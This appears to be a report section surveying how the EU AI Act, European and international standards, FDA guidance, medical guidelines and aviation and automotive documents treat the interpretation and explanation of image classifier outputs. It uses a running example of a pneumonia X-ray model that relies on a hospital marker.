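| TCAV | Activations, gradients and example images | In what share of pneumonia films does a shift towards "marker" raise the score? | How large is the effect, and are there shortcuts that nobody thought to test? |
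| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from very many images | Which recurring patterns do the activations contain, including ones nobody listed? | What does each pattern mean, and what is in the part that the dictionary misses? |
| Concept bottleneck model | A model built this way, with concept labels | Which named findings produced this score, and what happens if one is wrong? | Does the cloudiness score also carry information about the marker? |
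| Prototype network | A model built this way | Which fragments of training films does the model match with this one? | In what respect does the model treat them as alike? |

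## What general laws and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the broadest law that requires the makers of some image classifiers to help people interpret the outputs. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU product law. The X-ray model would normally qualify because it is a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, several kinds of police and border work, or monitoring students during exams. A classifier that watches students through a webcam and flags suspected cheating would therefore be high-risk.

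### Three articles of the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act's list of definitions includes neither "interpret" nor "transparent". For a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, interpreting a score of 0.87 could mean knowing that about 87 of every 100 films with this score show pneumonia, or knowing that the score came from a metal marker in the corner of the film. The wording allows both readings. A provider can meet the first with a table of test results, but the second calls for a faithful explanation of how the model produced the score.

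The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's capabilities and limitations, the measures for human oversight, and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A provider whose system lacks this ability could plausibly argue that the last item does not apply.

*Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes Article 13 as "requiring clear explanations", which goes beyond the article's operative words. It also defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used", a definition taken from an ISO/IEC report. By that definition, a provider that published every parameter of the X-ray model would be highly transparent, even if the radiologist still could not interpret its scores.

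Under Article 14, the provider must design a system so that the people who oversee it in use can "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The design must also let them disregard or reverse an output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act contains no method for telling correct interpretations from incorrect ones. The plausible but unfaithful heat map from section 1 would count as an interpretation tool, although a radiologist who trusted it would misinterpret the output. It is unclear whether a provider that supplied such a map would break the law, because Article 14 does not mention faithfulness.

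Article 86 gives people a right to explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". For the exam classifier, this could involve very little. A university might tell a student that software flagged her for looking away from the screen nine times, that a member of staff watched the recordings, and that the university then cancelled her result. That would cover both points without telling her whether the classifier reacts to her glasses, which the university may not know either.

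The patient at hospital C probably has no right under Article 86, which covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. The X-ray model is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because of a use listed in Annex III. The patient could have the right if the hospital used the model for emergency triage, which Annex III lists. Data protection law may also help. VDE notes that people subject to an automated decision within the meaning of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, can have a right to comprehensible information on how the deployer used their personal data.

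None of the high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Commission, they were originally to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of support tools, including technical standards. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The provider of the exam classifier therefore has about fourteen months to establish what "interpret" means, and the provider of the X-ray model has almost two years.

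### How a harmonised standard gets its legal force

Both providers will probably look for the answer in technical standards. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards bodies. The European Commission described this procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

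The Commission first sends a request to one or more of three recognised bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. They can refuse a request, but they accepted this one. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021, and experts in its working groups write the drafts by consensus. Each draft then goes out for public enquiry. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries had 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, to vote and comment on the committee's draft quality management standard, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. The committee deals with the comments, and a further formal vote may follow before publication.

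A published standard gains legal effect only after the Commission has assessed whether it meets the essential requirements it is supposed to cover and has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat its system as compliant with those requirements unless there is evidence to the contrary. A provider can also demonstrate compliance another way, but it bears the effort and risk. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. When the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act.

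A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it lists as covered. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires every harmonised standard to include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists the requirements the standard leaves out. If a transparency standard covered instructions for use but not the interpretation of outputs, following it would create no presumption of conformity for interpretation.

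The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data, cybersecurity, conformity assessment, transparency and human oversight, but not explainability. The only specific instruction on transparency is to cover all elements of Article 13, and the only one on human oversight is to cover all elements of Article 14. The instructions on accuracy are much more detailed. The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics, and must set out metrics for particular kinds of system where this is justified. The committee is not required to do the same for explanations, but it could, since the request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" in all the standards where applicable.

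The request may also slow the adoption of newer methods, because standards must reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as established good practice, not experimental research. Grad-CAM might qualify because it has been used for a long time. Sparse autoencoders would have more difficulty, because retraining one can replace up to half of its dictionary. Long use does not show that a method is faithful, so this rule could favour a familiar heat map over a better explanation.

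### The work of JTC 21

The committee, JTC 21, is well behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission's request of 23 June 2025 set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which they missed. CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards. By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 more under development, according to the Luxembourg data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

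One of the 18 is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. ("EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft.) According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it sets requirements for establishing and running a quality management system in an organisation that provides AI systems. Adam Leon Smith explains that quality here means compliance with the whole Act. The standard therefore covers the provider's procedures, and a company could conscientiously document for years who tests its X-ray model, who signs off the results and how it handles complaints from hospitals without anyone noticing the marker. The standard's catalogue entry, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), links it to the Commission's requests and repeats that the presumption begins only with citation.

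The risk management standard, prEN 18228, has moved more slowly. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, and that a revised scope was still awaiting approval.

Interpretation of outputs belongs mainly to prEN 18229, a series in several parts, and catalogues list different subjects for part 2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2*, a project page of the German standards institute, has the title "Accuracy and robustness" but an abstract about transparency. An older DIN entry for the same work item has accuracy and robustness in both title and abstract. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has transparency in both, and Portail Qualité and VDE also use the title "Transparency". In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute still listed part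 3 as "Transparency and human oversight" (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)), whereas the August draft of part 3 covers only human oversight. The committee seems to have rearranged the series, and the catalogues were updated at different times. Part 2 is therefore now the transparency standard, and the title on DIN's page looks outdated.

DIN dates the German draft edition of part 2 to January 2027. Unless the Commission extends its request, which expires on 28 February 2027, the committee would have very little time to hold an enquiry and deal with the comments. This delay matters more for interpretability than the others because the committee has to decide in part 2 what Article 13 means by "interpret".

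Part 3, on human oversight, is further along. DIN published the German draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 3* (2026) lists three kinds of oversight measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. It also lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. A clause on "interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools" covers support and training material for the people responsible for oversight, and another covers testing for automation bias.

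A test for automation bias could be valuable at hospital C. The provider might show radiologists films that the model gets wrong and count how often they follow it. This would test the reader and the software together, and could reveal that a convincing heat map makes radiologists follow wrong scores more often. It would not establish whether the map is faithful, and the draft's contents list has no heading for that question. The clauses on automation bias and on support for interpreting outputs all begin on the same page, so the draft can't cover either subject at length. The special rules for remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26.

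### Do the computer vision drafts test explanations?

JTC 21 has also drafted a standard for computer vision, prEN 18281. Its contents list and scope show that it measures the quality of a system's results and does not test explanations. The March 2026 enquiry draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence – Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), has 39 entries after the introduction in its clause on evaluation methods, including accuracy, precision and recall, errors in estimated depth, and measures of how realistic a generated image looks. None concerns attribution maps, concepts or faithfulness. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence – Evaluation methods* (2026), has the same entries. The draft covers only automated methods, which excludes qualities that people assess by judgement or visual inspection, and it gives interpretability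 as an example of these.

One of the metrics, expected calibration error (ECE), comes close to what the radiologist needs, because it compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. The evaluator sorts the n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is the average confidence. Take a simplified X-ray model that reads only the marker. It gives every marked film from hospital A a pneumonia score of 0.8, and every unmarked film from hospital B a score of 0.1, which amounts to 0.9 confidence in "no pneumonia". At A, 80% of patients have pneumonia, and at B, 90% do not. Confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is 0, a perfect result for a model that ignores the lungs. At hospital C, where every film has a marker and 10% of patients are ill, the model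 predicts pneumonia every time with confidence 0.8 and is right 10% of the time. The ECE is now 0.7.

The draft partly guards against testing only on films from A and B. It says that evaluation datasets "should be statistically representative of real-world operating conditions", and its scope warns that the metrics do not guarantee stable performance in every place of use. In standards, however, "should" marks only a recommendation. Requirements use "shall", which the draft applies, for example, to making every metric reproducible and correcting for unbalanced classes. It sets no general pass mark, even for accuracy, because the right metric depends on the task, and it gives typical ranges of values only as information.

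The legal role of prEN 18281 is also uncertain. JTC 21 prepared it under a Commission request, but its contents list shows no Annex Z, which the draft on human oversight already has. Without this annex, the standard could not create a presumption of conformity with any article of the Act, although the committee may still add it.

The companion draft prEN 18288, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence – Taxonomy of AI tasks in computer vision* (April 2026), supplies the vocabulary for what vision systems do, such as finding objects, comparing images or estimating depth. It contains no tests. It lists "image classification", which is the X-ray model's task, separately from "object classification". The clause in prEN 18281 that assigns metrics to tasks has a heading for object classification but none for image classification, so the provider of the X-ray model would have to rely largely on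 ISO/IEC 4213, a general standard on measuring classifiers that prEN 18281 refers to. The taxonomy also includes "saliency detection". In computer vision, this usually means finding the parts of a picture that would catch a viewer's eye, which a buyer could confuse with producing the kind of saliency map described in section 2.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The most detailed general document on explanations is the technical specification TS 6254, which ISO/IEC published in September 2025 and whose definitions of explainability and transparency appear in Section 1. It describes methods and helps organisations choose among them, but no law requires anyone to follow it. JTC 21 could not simply adopt it as a harmonised standard, because the Commission's request allows international standards as a basis only if they fit the purpose and approach of the Act.

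The specification distinguishes ten kinds of party with an interest in explanations: users, developers, providers of products or services, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, the subjects of decisions, and authorities such as regulators. One of its example users is a doctor who considers overruling an automated diagnosis because it is atypical, and who would want to know whether the model had gone wrong. Another is a doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness, and who would want to know how to justify her conclusion to somebody else. The same doctor could need both explanations for the same image.

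ISO/IEC give guidance for eight stages of a system's life: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. For design, validation and deployment, they treat the explanation tool as a component that a team has to build, evaluate and install, and deal separately with how explanations help with the rest of the work. For the X-ray model, a team would evaluate the tool by checking whether its heat maps are any good, and would use explanations to evaluate the system by looking through the maps for signs of a shortcut. A team that looks for shortcuts without first checking the maps may be relying on faulty ones.

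ISO/IEC sort the methods into four main classes. Empirical analysis covers error analysis, special test datasets and ablation, which removes something and observes the effect. Post hoc methods, local and global, would include most of the techniques in section 2. Inherently interpretable components would include concept bottleneck models. The fourth class, "architecture- and task-driven" methods, includes systems that process an input in several visible steps or generate a rationale as an extra output. To help with choosing a method, ISO/IEC list properties such as the audience's expertise, the completeness and depth of the explanation, and how much access to the model a method needs.

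A provider could use the term "explanation" correctly under ISO/IEC TS 6254 and still mislead people, which could matter in a dispute. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an explanation can express either a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the system's decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. For example, the X-ray software might display "cloudiness in the lower left lung" when the cloudiness is really there. A radiologist could diagnose pneumonia from it, so the text is a justification, and therefore an explanation, even if the model used only the marker.

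The defined term "behavioural accuracy" suggests a test. It means the agreement between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the decisions that the system actually makes. An evaluator could turn an explanation into a rule, apply it to many films and count how often it matches the model. But a false explanation can score well. Suppose all the pneumonia films from hospitals A and B show cloudy lungs, none of the other films do, and the model classifies a film as pneumonia whenever it finds a marker. The false rule "cloudy lung means pneumonia" would match the model on A's 4,000 pneumonia films and B's 4,500 healthy ones, which is 85% of the 10,000. The rule would fail only on films that have cloudy lungs or the marker but not both, so the evaluator would have to collect many of those.

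ISO/IEC TS 6254 devotes about two pages to assessing the explanation component and some 25 to the methods themselves. Annex C sets out concerns and limitations in about four pages. The annex is "informative", meaning that it contains no requirements, but ISO/IEC make their whole discussion of what the parties can hope to achieve subject to it. A buyer who is told that a product's heat maps "follow TS 6254" can conclude that the method belongs to a recognised class, but not that the maps have passed any test.

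### Other general documents

ISO/IEC 12792:2025 covers transparency rather than explanation. According to DIN's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, it lists and defines the information that different parties may need about an AI system. A provider could use it as a checklist when writing the data sheet for the X-ray model, for example to make sure the sheet includes where the training films came from. The standard only classifies information, and does not set a pass mark or a test for explanations.

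The engineering association IEEE has one finished document on explainable AI, IEEE 2894-2024. It is a non-binding guide to an architectural framework, and covers types of method, the situations that suit them, and ways of evaluating them. An unfinished IEEE project, P2976, aims to define the requirements a method or system must meet to be called explainable, with separate levels for partial and full explainability.

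The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, in 2021. The principles are voluntary: (1) a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs; (2) the intended audience should be able to understand these explanations; (3) the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output; and (4) the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. The third principle, "explanation accuracy", is what section 1 called faithfulness, and it would exclude the sentence about the cloudy lung. The fourth would require the X-ray model to recognise that hospital C's films differ from those it learned from. NIST set no thresholds for meeting the principles, and Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers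 were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance is for organisations that use personal data, and it distinguishes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, how the organisation has ensured fairness, how safe and accurate the system is, and what effects it may have. Only the first depends on interpreting the model, and an organisation with good records could provide the other five. The data protection law behind the guidance is binding, but the guidance itself is not a statutory code and sets no numerical standard for an acceptable explanation.

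The table compares the documents as they stood in early October 2026.

| Document | Does it bind? | Pass mark for explanations? | Test of explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 86 | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
| EN 18286 (quality management) | No, but creates a presumption of conformity once cited | No; concerns the provider's procedures | No |
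| prEN 18229-2 (transparency) | Draft | Open until the text is final | Open until the text is final |
| prEN 18229-3 (human oversight) | Draft | None in the contents list | Has a clause on testing for automation bias, none on faithfulness |
| prEN 18281 (evaluation of vision systems) | Draft | No | No; tests results only |
| prEN 18288 (vision tasks) | Draft | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No | No | Gives advice on evaluation and defines behavioural accuracy |
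| ISO/IEC 12792 | No | No | No |
| IEEE 2894-2024 | No | No | Gives general guidance on evaluation |
| IEEE P2976 | Unfinished | Intended | Open until the text is final |
| NISTIR 8312 | No | No | Names explanation accuracy as a principle, without a set test |
| ICO guidance | No, though the law behind it does | No | No |

### The complaint about openness

The experts in JTC 21 have considerable freedom to decide what the AI Act's vague words will mean in practice, and outsiders cannot easily find out who they are or how they argue. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about this to the European Ombudsman. It cited two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The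 organisation argued that such standards should therefore also be drafted openly, and that a few large companies dominated the work on AI. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

The Commission's earlier answers support part of the complaint. In August 2025 it told the organisation that the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The European Ombudsman, in her questions to the Commission, also quoted it as saying that JTC 21 shares its minutes among participants but that data protection and copyright prevent wider release. Protecting personal data is a fair reason for caution about individuals' names, but a weaker reason for withholding an edited record of the arguments from the public.

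In its formal reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail. Seven of its officials had registered as observers and advisers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards. The officials explain the law to the experts but do not write the standards. The Commission described standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based", and said that it could check whether a standard fits the law but could not interfere with the technical content. It also cited the duty of CEN and CENELEC to report on who takes part. It said these reports were due every six months, but its own 2025 request requires them every three. These safeguards all give information to the Commission, and an outsider could not learn from them which company, if any, had argued against a faithfulness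 test for heat maps.

The case against JTC 21 is weaker on participation. Under the rights set out in CEN and CENELEC (2026), organisations that EU law recognises as representing societal interests can send experts to any working group with the same rights as the other experts, see the working documents, comment on drafts, and file opinions that everyone can read during a vote. In the technical committees, they are only observers. These rights also don't include funding for an expert's time. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls for funding and training for trade unions, civil society and small firms, and for easier public access to standards. In Germany, a patient group that wanted to read the draft on human oversight had to pay at least €105.20.

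In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman wrote that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness in its reply, but that important issues about transparency remained. The Court had ruled on finished standards and taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting before 16 June 2026 to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more open while they are drafting, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

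## Rules and guidelines for medicine, aviation and cars

The high-risk duties of the EU AI Act will apply directly to the X-ray model, but not to a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot or pedestrians for a car. For aircraft and road vehicles, the Act only obliges the EU to take those duties into account when it writes later rules for each sector. Aviation and vehicle regulators therefore decide most of what the makers of these systems have to explain. Medicine also has its own regulators, and the American one has published detailed advice on AI.

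### What the FDA expects of imaging devices

A company that wants to sell the X-ray model in the United States needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued joint principles on transparency (Craven, *FDA, Health Canada, MHRA release guiding principles on transparency*, 2024). The principles, set out in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, define a device's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, and "explainability" as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in an understandable way. They treat both as aspects of transparency, whereas ISO/IEC treat transparency and explainability as separate properties.

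The three regulators say that providing a device's logic is "valuable" when the logic is available and easily understood. A provider could leave it out by arguing that a network with millions of parameters has no easily understood logic. The principles also recommend disclosing known biases, patient groups missing from the data, and ways to test a device locally before using it. None of this is binding, because the regulators offer the principles only as "considerations".

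FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) gives much more detail about what a company should put in its application. It recommends describing each model fully enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. This description covers how the company made the model, so an FDA reviewer could in principle rebuild the X-ray model, including its reliance on the marker, and still not know why it gave a film a score of 0.87.

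The labelling, which includes the user manual, should explain what the output means, where the development data came from, how well the device performs and what its known limitations are. It should also explain anything extra the device displays to put the output in context, such as a heat map. An appendix warns that explanation tools "could also significantly mislead users" unless the company designs and validates them well for their users. It says companies should validate such tools "through appropriate testing" but names no particular test. A company might therefore test only whether radiologists understand its heat map, which would not establish that the map is faithful.

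The draft does not recommend that every device explain its individual outputs, and a company that adds a heat map takes on extra validation work. This gives companies a reason to leave heat maps out. That incentive will not bring explanations into hospitals, but it could be sensible because a bad map can be very misleading.

The FDA's advice on test data is more likely to reveal a model's reliance on the marker. The agency says that test films should generally come from sites that did not supply development data, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also says the company should report performance separately by site and by equipment. Suppose a company tests a simplified model that predicts pneumonia if and only if a film has the marker. It uses equal numbers of films from three new hospitals, each with pneumonia on 10% of its films. One hospital marks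 every film and the other two mark none. Accuracy is 10% at the first hospital and 90% at the other two, where the model misses every case of pneumonia. Overall accuracy is about 63%.

Such results would clearly show that something differs between the sites, but someone would still have to identify the marker as the cause. The test would not reveal the problem if all three hospitals marked their sicker patients' films, as hospital A in effect did.

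The FDA also recommends a public summary that gives the model's type, the size and source of its datasets, and the statistical confidence of its predictions. A company could present this as a model card, a short standard description of a model. To support this, the FDA cites research in which model cards increased users' trust, and it says that appropriate transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. Neither result shows that the information was useful, since greater willingness to use the X-ray model at hospital C would harm patients. The draft does recognise that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, so a sentence in the manual about metal markers would probably not satisfy the FDA.

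US law gives weight to explanations in one exemption, for software that advises health professionals. Such software can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) notes that the FDA issued guidance on this boundary in January 2026. A program that suggests treatments from a patient's record might avoid FDA review partly by showing its reasons. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so the X-ray model remains a device however well its maker explains it.

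The January 2025 guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that the FDA had made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months. In August 2025, the agency finished a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). Under such a plan, a company describes future changes to a model in its application and can then make them without applying again. For example, the maker of the X-ray model might get advance approval to retrain it on films with the margins cropped, but the plan does not require the company to explain any output.

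In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper as neither draft guidance nor policy.

Binding duties come from the FDA's rules for particular device types. For software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images, a regulation requires a detailed description of the algorithm and test results showing that readers perform better with the software. A company can meet the performance requirement without anyone knowing why the software marks particular areas. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a more recent example, a final order on software that analyses pictures from a swallowable camera. The order sets "special controls" against risks such as algorithm failure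 and false positives.

### Professional guidelines for medical imaging

Researchers and clinicians have written voluntary guidelines that address explanations more directly. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021) sets out six principles for AI in medical imaging: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. It turns these into 55 checks for developers, evaluators, users and regulators. The consensus came from the experience of five large European imaging projects, a fairly narrow base. One fairness check recommends using explanations to find out why a particular output is unfair and what to do about it, so a weak explanation method could also weaken efforts to correct unfairness.

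A much larger group, of 117 experts from 50 countries, published a new edition for healthcare as a whole in the *BMJ* in 2025. They agreed on 30 recommendations after repeated rounds of feedback over about two years. Two of the recommendations concern explainability. The first is that developers should establish with users, at the design stage, whether the tool needs explanations and, if so, what kind, for what purpose and with what likely drawbacks. The second is that they should later evaluate the explanations, first with computational tests of correctness and then with users, to see how the explanations affect users' confidence and clinical performance.

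This plan fits the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility well. For example, if the X-ray model's heat map failed a deletion test like the one in section 2, the developer could drop the map before any radiologist relied on it. However, the guideline sets no pass mark for either evaluation, and agreement among 117 experts that developers should test explanations is not evidence that current methods would pass.

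INTRPRT, a Johns Hopkins University guideline, starts with the users. In *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that transparency is a relationship between a model and a particular user, so developers cannot build it without knowing who that user is. To check whether developers knew their users, Chen and colleagues searched three databases for papers from January 2012 to July 2021. Of 2,508 records, 68 described transparent models for medical images and met the inclusion criteria.

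None of the 68 papers reported studying users' needs before building the model. Only 30 named an intended user, always a clinician. Clinicians and engineers co-wrote 33 of the papers, but only three papers evaluated the model with its intended users. Many of the others presented a few example images, such as attribution maps. Chen and colleagues point out that a few selected examples are weak evidence of how useful a method is on other images.

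The name INTRPRT stands for six themes (incorporation, interpretability, target, reporting, prior and task), from which the researchers derived six steps:

1. Specify the clinical situation, its requirements and the users.
2. Justify the chosen kind of transparency, and state how strong the evidence for it is.
3. Show that the model follows this justification.
4. Decide how to present the information to users.
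5. Report how well the model performs its task.
6. Test the explanations for correctness and for their effect on users.

The second step uses four levels of evidence. At level 0, the developer of the X-ray model adds Grad-CAM without asking anyone. A single survey of radiologists counts as level 1, because the radiologists cannot correct the developer's conclusions. At level 2, the developer relies on published knowledge, such as a clinical guideline on recognising pneumonia. At level 3, the developer shows radiologists successive versions and revises the design after each round. Chen and colleagues include level 2 partly because doctors have little time for repeated studies.

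The last step of INTRPRT has a weakness. Chen and colleagues define correctness as agreement between the information the user receives and the justification for providing it. If the justification is that radiologists diagnose pneumonia from cloudy areas of the lung, a map that highlights cloudy areas meets this definition even if the model uses only the marker. The researchers probably did not intend this result, since they warn that post hoc explanations need particular care because they may come from a second model. But a developer who applied the definition literally could approve a plausible but unfaithful map. The levels of evidence do not prevent this, since they measure how well the developer understands the users, not how well the explanation matches the model.

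Two reporting checklists have the narrower purpose of making authors describe what they did. One is CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, which was published in 2020 with 42 items. One item covers methods of explanation, such as saliency maps, and how the authors validated them. It applies only if the authors used such a method, and a 2024 update kept it. An author who truthfully writes "we produced Grad-CAM maps and did not validate them" complies with the item. That statement still helps readers, who would otherwise have to guess whether any validation took place.

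DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers the first small studies of a decision support system with real clinicians and patients. The FDA's draft lists it as a resource for planning clinical studies. None of DECIDE-AI's 17 AI-specific items is devoted to explainability. Authors should report how the system presents its outputs, how usable it is, and how often and why users disagree with it. In a study of the X-ray model at hospital C, these reports might well reveal the problem, because radiologists would start rejecting positive scores on healthy patients and could say so. They can judge the output against the film without any explanation of the model.

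Authors usually turn to such checklists after they have built the system. Chen and colleagues object that by then it is too late to ask whether the chosen explanation suited anyone, and that authors can complete a checklist without having a good answer to that question.

### Aviation: engineers and pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the audiences for explanations more clearly than any of the medical documents. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) covers systems that assist a person (level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (level 2). One of its examples is a camera system that uses a neural network to locate the runway during landing.

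The concept paper sets separate objectives for "development and post-ops" explainability and "operational" explainability. The first kind is for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need it before the system enters service or after a flight. The applicant (the company seeking approval) should identify these people and their expertise, work out what each group needs to know, and document the methods that will provide it. The system should also indicate the level of confidence in its output, monitor whether its inputs stay within its design conditions, and record enough data to explain its behaviour after a flight.

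Operational explainability is for the people who use the system in service, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The applicant should determine whether these users need an explanation for each output that matters to their task. If they do, the explanation should be clear, suit their expertise and the situation, and arrive when they can use it. Users should be able to request more detail. The applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid.

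Pilots and engineers need different information about a vision model because pilots have much less time to study it. An airliner on final approach flies at about 70 metres per second, so it travels about 210 metres while a pilot spends three seconds studying a heat map. The pilot may be able to use only an outline of the runway drawn over the camera image, with a warning when confidence is low. Months earlier, an engineer could examine attribution maps for thousands of approaches to see whether the network relies on the runway or on, say, a motorway beside it at most of the training airports. An engineer who found such a fault could also correct it, but a pilot could only stop using the system.

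Input monitoring has no direct counterpart in the heat maps of section 2, but it would have helped at hospital C if the monitor had tracked the share of marked films. It might have shown that 100% of films there were marked, compared with 50% in training. A monitor that checked only brightness and resolution would not have detected this difference.

EASA's objective on validity comes closest to a requirement for faithfulness, although the concept paper sets no measure or threshold for it. An applicant could argue that an explanation is valid because pilots make better decisions with it, but Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the misleading text highlights shows that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. The concept paper is also guidance rather than law. EASA began turning it into rules with a proposal in November 2025, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026.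 The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them, and is part of the agency's response to the AI Act. EASA planned to follow it with a second proposal applying the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

### Cars and industrial vision

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the main international document on the safety of AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard, and a PAS is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements two existing standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously without any fault, such as a network that overlooks a pedestrian even though the camera works perfectly.

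Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer builds an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. For a pedestrian detector, the manufacturer would start with a requirement for the whole car, such as braking in time for people on the road, and use it to set how often the detector may miss someone at a given distance. It would then show that the detector meets this limit and that the training and test images cover the relevant conditions, including night, rain and people in wheelchairs. It might add a radar that can trigger braking when the camera-based detector fails, and it would have to keep monitoring for new problems after the cars go on sale.

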